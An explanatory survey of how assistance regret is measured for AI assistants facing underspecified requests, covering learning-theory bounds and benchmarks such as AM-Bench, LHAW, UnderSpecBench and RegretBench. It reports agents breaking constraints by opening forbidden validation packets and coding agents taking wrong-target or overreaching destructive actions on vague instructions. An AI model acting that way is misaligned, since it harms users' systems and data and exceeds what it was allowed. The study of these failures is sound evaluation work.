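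Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give fast learning algorithms for both sides. The user's algorithm works out a good pair of policies and rarely changes it. The assistant's algorithm learns separately, for each user action, which response earns the most, and adjusts when the user's policy changes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, total assistance regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), so the average loss per round shrinks as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two sides agree beforehand on a code for communicating a new policy through the user's actions, the total grows only as T^(1/2), and halving the average loss takes four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

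These rates describe the very long run. The T^(3/4) bound also contains a factor that depends on the number of actions. If the user and the assistant have ten actions each, this factor is about 100, and the bound guarantees nothing until roughly 100 million rounds have passed. The researchers think the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary. A larger difficulty is that the user must also run an algorithm, which few people booking a table will do.

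Both guarantees also compare the pair with only 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reward. This fraction comes from the maximum coverage problem. Suppose the user has k signals, each of which makes the assistant take one action, and each action satisfies some of the users. Finding the best policies means choosing k actions that together satisfy as many users as possible. One quick method is to add actions one at a time, always choosing the one that satisfies the most users not yet satisfied. Each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible result, so after k choices the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of that result, which is below 1/e, or about 37%.

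In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that guaranteeing more than 63% is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues achieve the same 63% with a different method, and show that no fast algorithm can do better unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The limit is on computation, so it matters for large problems but not for one with two branches, where anyone can check every policy.

A guarantee of 63% is also easy to meet. If the best pair earns 0.80 in the restaurant example, the guarantee requires only 0.51. The assistant that always books A earns 0.56, so it passes despite a regret of 0.24 against the oracle.

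### What carries over to conversation

Language models can find a hidden target by asking questions that repeatedly halve the possibilities, but errors accumulate. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tested six current models on a guessing game. One copy of a model saw N paragraphs and asked yes-or-no questions, and another copy, which saw only the target paragraph, answered them. The first copy could ask log₂N questions, just enough to find the target if every question split the remaining paragraphs evenly. Across the five best models, the win rate was 95% with four paragraphs and 55% with 1,024, falling by about 7% with each additional question.

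Roughly half of the losses came from wrong answers, and most of the others came from questions that never distinguished the target from another paragraph. After a wrong answer, the questioner ruled out the target and could not discover the mistake. The entropy bound does not account for such errors, because it assumes that users never reject a suggestion that suits them. Real users may answer more or less reliably than these models did, but they will sometimes misread a question or dismiss a good suggestion.

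The proof also assumes that the assistant sees what the user does after rejecting a suggestion. In conversation, the user may just say no. Suppose a user wants one of eight equally likely folders and the assistant suggests them one at a time. If the user opens the right folder after the first bad suggestion, the assistant has made one mistake. If the user only declines, it makes 3.5 mistakes on average and as many as seven, both above the ceiling of 3.

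Machine-learning theorists have studied the same problem in classification, where a learner picks one label from a list. Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, proved that when one of the rules the learner considers labels everything correctly, hearing only "right" or "wrong" instead of the correct label can multiply its errors by at most 8 × |Y| × log|Y|, where |Y| is the number of labels. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) reports that for some problems, learners that make no random choices cannot avoid an increase by a factor of about |Y| × log|Y|, and proves an analogous result for learners that do. An assistant should therefore learn much more from a correction such as "no, the other branch" than from "no" alone.

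Once an assistant can act, the least realistic assumption is that its mistakes are harmless. A user can dismiss a wrong draft in a few seconds but may be unable to reverse a wrong payment. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most algorithms with regret guarantees learn by trying everything, which is acceptable only if they can recover from every mistake. They study a learner that can make irreparable mistakes but can also ask a mentor for help. In general, it must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is learnable in a standard technical sense, the learner's regret and the rate at which it asks for help can both fall towards zero.

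The theorems also assume a lot about how users behave. In the helper-action model, for example, the assistant knows which actions are acceptable for each goal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that small errors in a model of human behavior can, in contrived cases, lead to arbitrarily large errors about what the person wants. Under assumptions Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, the error about what the person wants grows only in proportion to the error in the model, so improving the model helps.

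A user's preferences are harder to infer while the user is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people whose choices improve until their average regret approaches zero. In general, an observer can infer only which action such a person prefers in each situation, not how much worse the alternatives would be. An assistant that knows only this can book the right branch, but it can't decide what to offer when that branch is full, or whether a question is worth the user's time.

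The entropy bound and the decoder theorem also assume that the goal stays fixed for the whole episode. Assistance regret allows preferences to change from round to round, provided that the changes don't depend on what the user and assistant do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that assistance regret can grow in proportion to time if the changes do depend on those actions. In their example with three preferences and two user actions, the user and assistant lose at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they practise.

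A finite list of goals can be long without making the ceiling large, because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of the list's length. Twenty independent yes-or-no details make about a million goals but only 20 bits. The ceiling becomes useless when there are very many details. In the Minecraft game with 10^400 possible houses, the entropy would be about 1,330 bits if all houses were equally likely, but the simulated human needed only 200 actions to build alone.

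Entropy also counts details that don't affect what the assistant should do. Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024), in *On Bits and Bandits*, avoid this by counting actions instead of goals. They consider an agent that chooses repeatedly among K actions and gathers at most R bits of information about which is best. In the worst case, its regret over T rounds is at least on the order of √(T × K × log K / R), so four times as much information halves this lower bound. With no information at all, regret grows in proportion to T. The agent can get this information by making mistakes or from an outside source, which for an assistant could be the user's answer to a question.

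Leaving the user's actual goal off the list is worse than making the list long, because the KL term becomes infinite. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) therefore let the list grow and shrink during a conversation. Someone who asks for cake ingredients may later specify a vanilla cake for twelve, then rule out dairy. A language model proposes possible goals, removes those that no longer fit and ranks the rest. Exact inference over such a list is intractable, and the researchers do not claim that their method is optimal or that it will settle on the right answer.

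*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), the RegretBench paper, instead keeps the list of actions fixed. It lets an assistant ask questions in its own words and matches each question to a predefined action. It can then calculate regret against a strong reference strategy, but the paper doesn't claim that this strategy is the best possible across everything an assistant could say.

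## Tests that withhold part of the request

An evaluator who writes the task already knows what the user wants, which removes one of the main obstacles to measuring regret. The evaluator starts with a complete request whose result is easy to check, then removes or delays some of the details while keeping the same standard for success. The evaluator then estimates regret by subtracting the system's score on the shortened request from its score on the complete one.

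To test the restaurant assistant, an evaluator could take 100 requests that name a branch, 70 for A and 30 for B, and delete the branch from each. An assistant that books A whenever the branch is missing would succeed on about 80 of the complete requests and 56 of the shortened ones, so its regret would be 0.24. With one attempt at each request, chance would typically shift the estimate by about 0.05. Ten attempts at each would reduce this to less than 0.02, so careful evaluators run every task several times.

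### Spreading a request over several messages

The first large test of this kind delayed information instead of removing it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split about 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces they call shards. One instruction is a school maths problem about a boy who needs 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, while two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long until he is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages add the other facts one at a time. The other tasks were writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, captioning tables and summarising documents.

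Fifteen language models attempted the instructions under three conditions. In FULL, the model received the original instruction. In SHARDED, a second language model played the user and revealed at most one shard per message. It chose the shard that best fitted the conversation, so a model that asked a question could get the relevant fact in reply. In CONCAT, the model received all the shards at once as a bulleted list. Comparing FULL with CONCAT shows how much splitting and rewording the instruction lowered scores, and comparing CONCAT with SHARDED shows the effect of receiving the same facts over several messages. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which applies these conditions to questions about retrieved documents, requires CONCAT to reach at least 80% of the FULL score to check that the shards preserve the information.

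In the original test, scores under CONCAT averaged 95.1% of those under FULL, so the rewording lowered scores only slightly. Scores under SHARDED were 39% lower than under FULL. That figure averages the percentage drops on the six tasks, though the choice of average matters little here. GPT-4.1's mean score fell from 76 to 49 out of 100, a drop of 36%, while averaging its drops on the six tasks gives 38%.

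Most of this loss was avoidable. By the last message the model had every fact, and the scoring deducted nothing for the extra messages, so a model that did not commit to an answer before then could have scored about as well as under CONCAT. Laban and colleagues point out that the scoring favoured SHARDED, because a model could answer after every message and get credit for its best attempt. The models had not been told to expect further details, but hinting at this improved scores by only about 1%. Training seems to help much more. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to defer their answers, using only their own responses to fully stated requests as a guide to a good answer, and describes the problem as "largely closeable".

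The models' main mistake was to answer too early and then rely on what they had written. In an experiment on four of the tasks, the simulated user ended the conversation by telling the model that its earlier answers were wrong and restating every shard. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, still below its 90.9 under CONCAT. The final message contained the same facts as the CONCAT prompt, so the remaining gap of 14 points came from the earlier conversation. Regret includes this loss, because an assistant that knew the goal from the start would not have made the early guesses. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to a failure to grasp what the user intends rather than a lack of ability.

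Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per model and condition, so they could also divide the loss into two parts. They call a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction its *aptitude*, and the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores its *unreliability*. From FULL to SHARDED, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. On a typical instruction, a good run scored about 50 points higher than a bad one.

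Aptitude and unreliability need careful interpretation on the four tasks where every answer is either right or wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten FULL runs and in six of ten SHARDED runs. Its aptitude is 100 in both conditions, but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The split is useful because it shows that the model can do the task but sometimes fails on the same instruction. It doesn't change the regret, which depends only on the average score and is 40 points here.

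On 31 fairly complex instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points when each instruction came in one message to 49 when it was split across two. Splitting it further made comparatively little difference.

The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the ICLR conference. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues write in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (2026) that the committee discussed the paper's use of dated models but considered its conclusions still relevant. Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026), the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Later models showed similarly uneven progress in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), a test of eight models that also covers users who revise their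 requests. Spreading an unchanged task over several messages lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points on average, but GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept an accuracy of at least 85% on code.

### Leaving details out altogether

In a sharded conversation, the user eventually supplies every detail. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that never receive the missing details. It adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and preparing a sales report. Each agent combined a model with a *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its input. Pairing five models with four harnesses produced 20 agents.

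Each task has one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal (what to produce), the context (which sources or tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do) are either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the complete request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. When the goal is ambiguous, the request is for a suitable summary of the file. When the goal is missing, the request gives the file's location and some access rules but doesn't mention any result. Each pair runs every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

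A run succeeds only if the agent completes the original task and obeys the original constraints. The table gives the results as percentages. Its last two columns show how often agents asked for information or permission, and the estimated success rate if somebody had answered.

| Request | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Asked | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
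| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

Agents that lacked a goal or context usually left the work unfinished, whereas agents that lacked constraints finished it but broke the rules. Completion rates alone would therefore miss the harm from missing constraints. Performance on complete requests was also a poor guide to performance on incomplete ones. The two GPT-5.6 models in the test had the highest success rates on complete requests but the lowest averages across the six incomplete versions, at 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest average on the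 incomplete versions, at 24.8%.

The 0% for missing constraints partly reflects how Huang and colleagues built the test. In a meeting-scheduling task, for example, the complete request forbids the agent from opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions call them private and unnecessary. The missing-constraint version omits the ban, describes the packet as "the complete validation packet for this task", and tells the agent to use any such material that seems useful. Opening the packet still counts as a violation. The construction rules allow such encouragement but don't require it, so it may not explain every failure.

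An oracle would know about the ban, so the whole fall from 76.5% to zero counts as regret. But in the scheduling task, even a very good assistant would break the rule unless it asked permission to do something the request apparently allowed, so this regret is a poor measure of carelessness. The ambiguous version is more informative because it still forbids access to clearly secret material, which gives a cautious agent some reason to stop and check. Agents obeyed the constraints in 46.6% of those runs.

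### Giving credit for unanswered questions

Nobody replied to the agents in AM-Bench. An agent that stopped to ask what it should produce had usually done the right thing, but its run counted as unfinished. The success rates therefore penalise asking, and Huang and colleagues estimate how much the questions might have been worth. For each run, let J be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if not, and let C be 1 if the agent asked something and 0 if not. Let F be the share of successes among the three full-information runs of the same task by the same model and harness. The estimated result is

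J with answers = (1 − C) × J + C × F

The average full-information result replaces the agent's own result in each run where the agent asked a question, and the other results stay the same. The estimated gain is the average of C × (F − J) over all runs.

When goals were missing, agents asked questions in 31.8% of runs. Full-information runs of the same tasks succeeded about 75.5 percentage points more often than the runs in which agents asked, so the gain is 0.318 × 75.5, or about 24 points. When constraints were missing, the difference was also large, about 65 points, but agents asked in only 4.9% of runs, so the gain is just 3.2 points. The formula counts only the runs in which agents asked, so it doesn't measure how much they could have gained by asking more often.

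The formula also assumes that one question supplies all the missing information and that the agent then performs as though it had known everything from the start. A real user might answer only the question asked. If an agent asks where to save a report, the user may not mention which files are off limits. The formula also ignores the user's time and anything the agent did before asking, including opening a forbidden file.

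Both scores are wrong for the restaurant assistant that always asks. Its true value is 0.70, so its true regret is 0.10. If nobody answers its questions, it books nothing and its regret appears to be 0.80, which is 0.70 too high and much worse than the 0.24 of the assistant that always books A. The formula gives it a value of 0.80 and no regret, which understates its regret by 0.10.

The choice also changed a ranking in AM-Bench. Agents using the NullClaw harness asked questions in 26.6% of incomplete runs, compared with 10.7% for the Codex harness. NullClaw had a lower observed success rate (19.9% against 22.2%) but a higher estimated success rate with answers (36.0% against 29.6%). Which harness is better depends on how well users would have answered and how much they would have minded being asked.

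### Letting a simulated user answer

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from the company Scale AI, removes one or two details from long tasks in three existing benchmarks, producing 285 shortened versions. It also gives agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, which is a language model given the original request. The simulated user answers only questions about the missing details and otherwise tells the agent to use its judgment.

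Pu and colleagues ran agents on each shortened task to find out whether the missing detail mattered. They call a gap *outcome-critical* if every run fails, *divergent* if the results vary, and *benign* if the agents reliably work out what is missing. They also discard versions that have become a different but clear task. For example, if a request for all users aged 18 to 34 loses its age range, an agent that returns all users has fulfilled the new request. Marking this as a failure would add regret caused only by the evaluator's editing.

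On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require various software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of the tasks with complete requests, 47% with shortened requests, and 78% with shortened requests when it could ask questions. GPT-5.2 solved 100%, 42%, and 74%. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of runs. AM-Bench's formula assumes that asking fully makes up for the missing information, so it would have put GPT-5.2's success rate close to 100%, far above the 74% measured here.

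Part of the remaining gap probably comes from how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three attempts, and they report a baseline of 100% for all three. Some of those successes may have been lucky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were not used to select tasks, had baselines of 87% and 93%. If the three models used for selection would score lower on a new attempt, the 100% baseline exaggerates their regret. An evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing tasks with one set of runs and measuring the baseline with another.

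These percentages also count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, which can reward guessing. In the restaurant example, an assistant that always books A succeeds 56% of the time on a single attempt, and one that picks a branch at random succeeds 40% of the time. With three attempts, the first solves only about 69% of requests, because it never helps users who want B, while the random guesser solves 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. The random guesser therefore scores higher, even though it would do worse for a real user, who gets only one attempt.

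In another LHAW experiment, Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer its questions or that the user was very busy and it should avoid interrupting. Across 300 runs, the agent asked the busy user 124 questions and raised its average score, which included partial credit, by 16.7 points. With the waiting user, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points.

The first 124 questions therefore added the equivalent of about 50 complete tasks, or 0.40 per question, and the other 142 added about 27, or 0.19 per question. The other 142 questions are worth asking if each question loses the user 0.10 of the value of a task, as in the restaurant example, but not if it loses 0.20. Pu and colleagues do not specify how much value the user loses per question.

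### Acting on the wrong thing

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that maintain software systems. An agent vaguely told to delete "the old one" could destroy something valuable, which would do much more harm than leaving the task unfinished. The paper's benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 kinds of task, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or feature of a tool. Every task comes in 32 wordings, which vary in how clearly they state the intended action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether a mistake would affect an isolated system or a shared one.

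The starting state and the correct action stay the same across all 32 wordings. After each run, a program compares the system with its earlier state to identify what the agent changed. A *wrong-target* action affects something other than the intended object, such as a different branch of the code. An *overreaching* action goes further than the task requires, for example by deleting the right file with a command that also clears the rest of the folder. Both kinds of action can occur in the same run.

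Vague targets were the most dangerous. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6% when the target was vaguest. Wrong-target actions rose from 9.6% to 75.1%, and overreaching ones from 31.4% to 87.0%. Agents still acted in 59.5% of runs, down from 70.9%. Whether a mistake would spread to a shared system made almost no difference to how often they acted.

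Ji and colleagues report that, among runs in which the agent acted, between 55.8% and 67.8% crossed a boundary, depending on the agent. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. Neither range measures regret, because agents also overreached when they knew the exact target. The increase from 31.4% to 87.0% is a better guide to the harm done by not knowing the target, although it also covers only runs in which the agent acted.

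Counting harmful actions separately from unfinished work makes it possible to weigh them differently. DeepSeek-V4 in the OpenCode harness completed the task safely in 36.8% of runs and crossed a boundary in 46.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code completed it safely in 21.4% and crossed a boundary in 27.0%. DeepSeek-V4 is better if a harmful action is no worse than unfinished work, but Haiku is better if the harm exceeds about 0.8 times the value of a success. Haiku also stopped to ask a question in 44.5% of runs, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-V4, so replies from a user would probably have helped Haiku far more.

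Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test either, but Ji and colleagues count questions separately from refusals and from runs that simply stop. They acknowledge that accepting only one correct action per task may sometimes penalise a reasonable alternative.

### Gaps that users would not leave

The details evaluators remove may not be the ones users omit. People often leave out what seems obvious to them or what they expect the assistant to assume, but a test may delete details that almost anyone would mention. For example, few users would send an agent the location of a file and a list of access rules without saying what they wanted.

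Suppose an evaluator collects complete restaurant requests, half for each branch, and deletes the branch from all of them. The assistant that always books A then has a value of 0.40 and a regret of 0.40. But perhaps real users who want B usually say so, because they know that A is the better-known branch. If only one in ten users who omit the branch wants B, the regret on those requests is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, a fifth of the regret measured in the test.

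The test would also rank the wrong policy first. It gives 0.70 for asking and 0.40 for booking A, but for these users booking A is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, slightly more than asking. Training the assistant on the test would make it ask too many questions.

A test can also underestimate the losses. Laban and colleagues think real losses are probably larger than the ones they measured, because their simulated user always reveals every fact and never misunderstands or gives up. They call the experiment a "stress test" rather than a direct measurement of natural conversation.

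Average regret also depends on how often users leave something out. All the shortened requests in these tests have something missing, but many real requests are clear. If a fifth of restaurant requests omit the branch, and regret is 0.24 on those and zero on the rest, the average over all requests is 0.048. UnderSpecBench gives its 32 wordings equal weight, although some must be much more common than others. An evaluator who knew how often users write each kind of request could reweight the results, but would still need to know what users usually want when they write the vague ones.

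## Scoring whole dialogues against a planner

Tests that withhold part of a request usually don't establish how much to penalize an assistant for asking a question, or how well it could have done without the missing detail. RegretBench, a July 2026 benchmark described in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, establishes both. It gives each conversation a single score and compares it with the score of a planner that also has to find out what the user wants.

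### How a dialogue earns its score

Each task starts from an ambiguous request, such as a question about who acted in the film *Red Dust*, a title that several films share. The benchmark lists the possible intents (here, the different films), the accepted answers for each, and the facts that tell them apart, such as the year of release. It picks one intent uniformly at random and hides it from the assistant.

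The assistant can answer at once or first ask up to five questions in its own words. A program matches each question to the closest entry on a fixed list, such as "ask the year". GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, plays the user and replies according to the hidden intent. If a question matches nothing on the list, the benchmark marks it as unsupported and counts it as revealing nothing.

The whole conversation then receives a reward:

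reward = U − C − P

U is 1 if the assistant settled on the right intent and 0 otherwise. C is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the assistant produced, multiplied by a fixed weight. P adds up penalties for unsupported questions, for questions asked after the intent was clear, and for failing to commit to an answer in time. Uncertain, off-topic or contradictory replies from the user also bring penalties. The assistant's value is the reward averaged over every intent of a request, and then over all requests.

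The researchers built 6,287 tasks from two collections of ambiguous questions and another 377 from product searches. They kept a question only if its wording showed that it was ambiguous and no single reading was much more likely than the others. For example, they dropped "What is Neymar known for?" because one reading is so likely that asking for clarification would be odd.

### A planner that has to ask

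For each request, RegretBench puts the planner in the oracle's place:

regret = V(planner) − V(assistant)

The planner chooses from the fixed list of questions, with the same question costs and the same limit on how many it can ask. It doesn't know the hidden intent, so it represents the best uninformed assistant, not an oracle. For the restaurant assistant that always books A, this kind of regret is 0.14 rather than 0.24.

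The planner has the full list of possible intents and a model of how the user replies, whereas the assistant sees only the conversation. An assistant that doesn't know about the restaurant's second branch would have no reason to ask about it, and the benchmark would count the loss as regret. The final response also has to match an accepted answer, so an assistant that works out which film the user means but gets the cast wrong may lose the point. Some of the measured regret therefore comes from gaps in the assistant's knowledge of the world, which a clarifying question would not fix.

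The planner's value is the assistant's reward plus the assistant's regret, which is about 0.996 for most models in the main test. An oracle could score at most 1, so the unavoidable loss is at most about 0.004, and nearly all the regret against an oracle would be avoidable too. The unavoidable loss is much smaller than the 0.10 in the restaurant example because RegretBench penalizes what the assistant writes but not the user's reply, and the planner evidently needs very few tokens to ask.

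### Similar success, different rewards

The table shows five of the models that the researchers tested on the ambiguous questions, with a cooperative user.

| Model | Success | Questions asked | Token cost | Penalties | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 75.4% | 1.16 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
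| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | 4.58 | 0.48 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

K2-Think V2 found the right intent almost as often as GPT-4.1, yet its reward was −4.24 against 0.66. It asked 3.4 times as many questions, which would annoy most users, but its token penalty was 40 times as high. K2-Think V2 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it replies, so its token count probably includes working that a user would never read. If so, the −4.24 reflects computation more than burden on the user.

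Llama 4 Scout is a fairer example of why success rate alone is not enough. It succeeded as often as GPT-4.1 but scored 0.22 lower, with about half the gap due to extra text and half to penalties. A user would notice the difference, since Scout asked almost one more question per conversation without getting more answers right.

### Normalised regret

A loss of 0.10 is serious if questions could have added only 0.14, and minor if they could have added 0.60. RegretBench therefore also divides regret by the most that clarification could have added:

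normalised regret = (V(planner) − V(assistant)) / max(V(planner) − V(guess), ε)

V(guess) is the value of the best immediate answer, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An assistant scores 0 if it does as well as the planner, 1 if it does only as well as guessing immediately, and more than 1 if it does worse.

In the restaurant example, the planner earns 0.70 and the best guess, booking A, earns 0.56, so the denominator is 0.14. Suppose an assistant asks which branch the user wants, gets the answer, and then asks again to be sure. It earns 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so its regret is 0.10 and its normalised regret is 0.10 / 0.14, or about 0.71. It always picks the right branch, but by asking twice it loses about 71% of what it could have gained by asking once instead of guessing.

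Llama 4 Scout's normalised regret of 0.97 means its questions gained almost nothing overall. Dividing the models' regrets by their normalised regrets gives a typical denominator of about 0.58, so an immediate guess was worth roughly 0.42, compared with the 0.44 Scout earned.

Averaging these scores gives too much weight to requests with a small denominator. Suppose an assistant has a regret of 0.07 on each of ten requests. On nine of them the denominator is 0.14, so it scores 0.5, but on the tenth the denominator is 0.01, so it scores 7. The average is 1.15, which makes the assistant look worse than guessing. Dividing the total regret, 0.70, by the sum of the denominators, 1.27, gives 0.55.

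If guessing is already the best policy, the score depends on an arbitrary constant, ε. Suppose asking about the branch carries a penalty of 0.30. The planner then books A and earns 0.56, while an assistant that asks earns 0.50. Its regret of 0.06 becomes a normalised regret of 6 if ε is 0.01 and 60 if ε is 0.001.

This probably has little effect on RegretBench's published averages. With at least two equally likely intents, a guess is right at most half the time, so the denominator is rarely much below 0.5 when the planner scores close to 1. The problem would become serious if someone added requests with one dominant reading, as many real requests have, or deducted points for taking up the user's time.

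### Difficult users and product searches

The researchers also tested two models with simulated users who were vague or contradicted themselves. With cooperative users, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick earned almost the same reward, 0.566 and 0.565. With vague users, Flash earned 0.433 and Maverick 0.529, and with contradictory users, Flash earned 0.400 and Maverick 0.490. A test with only cooperative users would not have shown this difference. Maverick's success rate was almost the same with cooperative users (77.5%) and contradictory ones (76.9%), but it needed 2.5 questions with contradictory users instead of 1.6.

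The planner's value stayed at about 0.99 even with contradictory users, so almost all of the extra loss counts against the assistants. That seems harsh, because a person who keeps changing their story would take up anyone's time. If the scoring included a penalty for that time, the planner would lose value too.

In product searches, where one request fits several products, three models asked between 2.1 and 2.9 questions on average. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest normalised regret, at 0.99, followed by Qwen 3.5 Flash at 1.07 and Grok 4.1 Fast at 2.01. Even after asking questions, none of them did noticeably better than an immediate recommendation would have.

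### Probabilities, prices and matching

Giving every intent the same probability can exaggerate regret. With an even split between the restaurant's two branches, always booking A would have a regret of 0.30 instead of 0.14. Dropping requests with a dominant reading reduces this error, but the filter could easily keep a request with a 70–30 split like the restaurant's.

How models rank can depend on the penalty for each token. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie at the penalty the researchers chose. If the models' behavior didn't change with the penalty, halving it would put Gemini ahead by 0.013 and doubling it would put GPT-4.1 ahead by 0.026.

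In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that asks a question only when it expects the answer to improve the result by more than a set penalty for asking. They compared it with other assistants over a range of penalties, which also covered long messages that the user has to write or read. On questions from one of RegretBench's source collections, their method with a small Llama model scored 0.537 for answer quality after an average of 1.9 questions and 0.553 after 5.6. Each additional question added about 0.004, which few users would think worth the effort.

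In another version of the test, users could correct a wrong answer. The assistant then asked fewer questions and relied on corrections, because answering first was often the quicker way to find out what the user meant. RegretBench treats the first answer as final, which suits an irreversible payment but overstates the harm of a wrong guess about a film.

Matching free-form questions to a fixed list introduces errors. RegretBench needs such a list because, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out, exact planning over natural language is intractable. Suppose the restaurant assistant asks whether the user means the branch by the river, and the list contains only a question about the street. The program may reject a good question. If this happened to one question in ten and the assistant then booked A, its average value would fall from 0.70 to 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.46 = 0.676, before any penalty.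 The planner picks directly from the list and avoids this error, so the assistant would show a regret of 0.024 caused entirely by the matching. The opposite error, accepting a vague question as a precise one, lowers the measured regret.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

RegretBench leaves a comparison with human users to future work, but other teams have made such comparisons. The most encouraging is *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which collected 909 conversations in which people worked with one of nine assistants on a maths problem or a document, and then had a language model play the user. With a plain prompt, ratings from the simulated conversations correlated with people's ratings at 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of each person's habits and knowledge raised these correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. The profiles also made the simulated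 messages more natural. Without them, simulated maths students wrote about 90 words per message, whereas people wrote 16.

A correlation shows that two sets of ratings rise and fall together. A simulator can therefore rank assistants fairly well and still score all of them too high. This matters for regret because regret depends on the actual values.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, and 77.8% of the time with the most favourable one. Simulated customers tended to volunteer names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, and they rarely lost patience. Only 1% of GPT-4o's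 messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The researchers wrote a prompt to correct these habits, which improved some of them but made the simulator less like people overall.

The error doesn't always inflate the agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 τ-bench tasks according to how often an agent had succeeded with simulated users. On tasks where it had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Chance explains some of this, since five failures in a row don't prove a task is impossible. Across all the tasks, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with these participants, against 50% in the simulated runs, so the errors largely cancelled out.

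Seshadri and colleagues also found that the simulated users represented some groups worse than others. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of African American Vernacular English speakers, and the simulated results were further from those of the second group. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. Simulation therefore seems to underrepresent failures that begin with what the user says, the kind a good clarifying question might prevent.

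One response is to train a simulator on what real users write. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, did this with hundreds of thousands of conversations. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of coding and maths tasks when a prompted assistant model played the user, but only 57.4% when the trained simulator did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic. In the τ-bench study, however, the agent did worse with the same simulator than with people, so a simulator that makes the task harder does not necessarily imitate people better. Zhou, Sun and colleagues think the simulator struggled to follow the instructions for its role.

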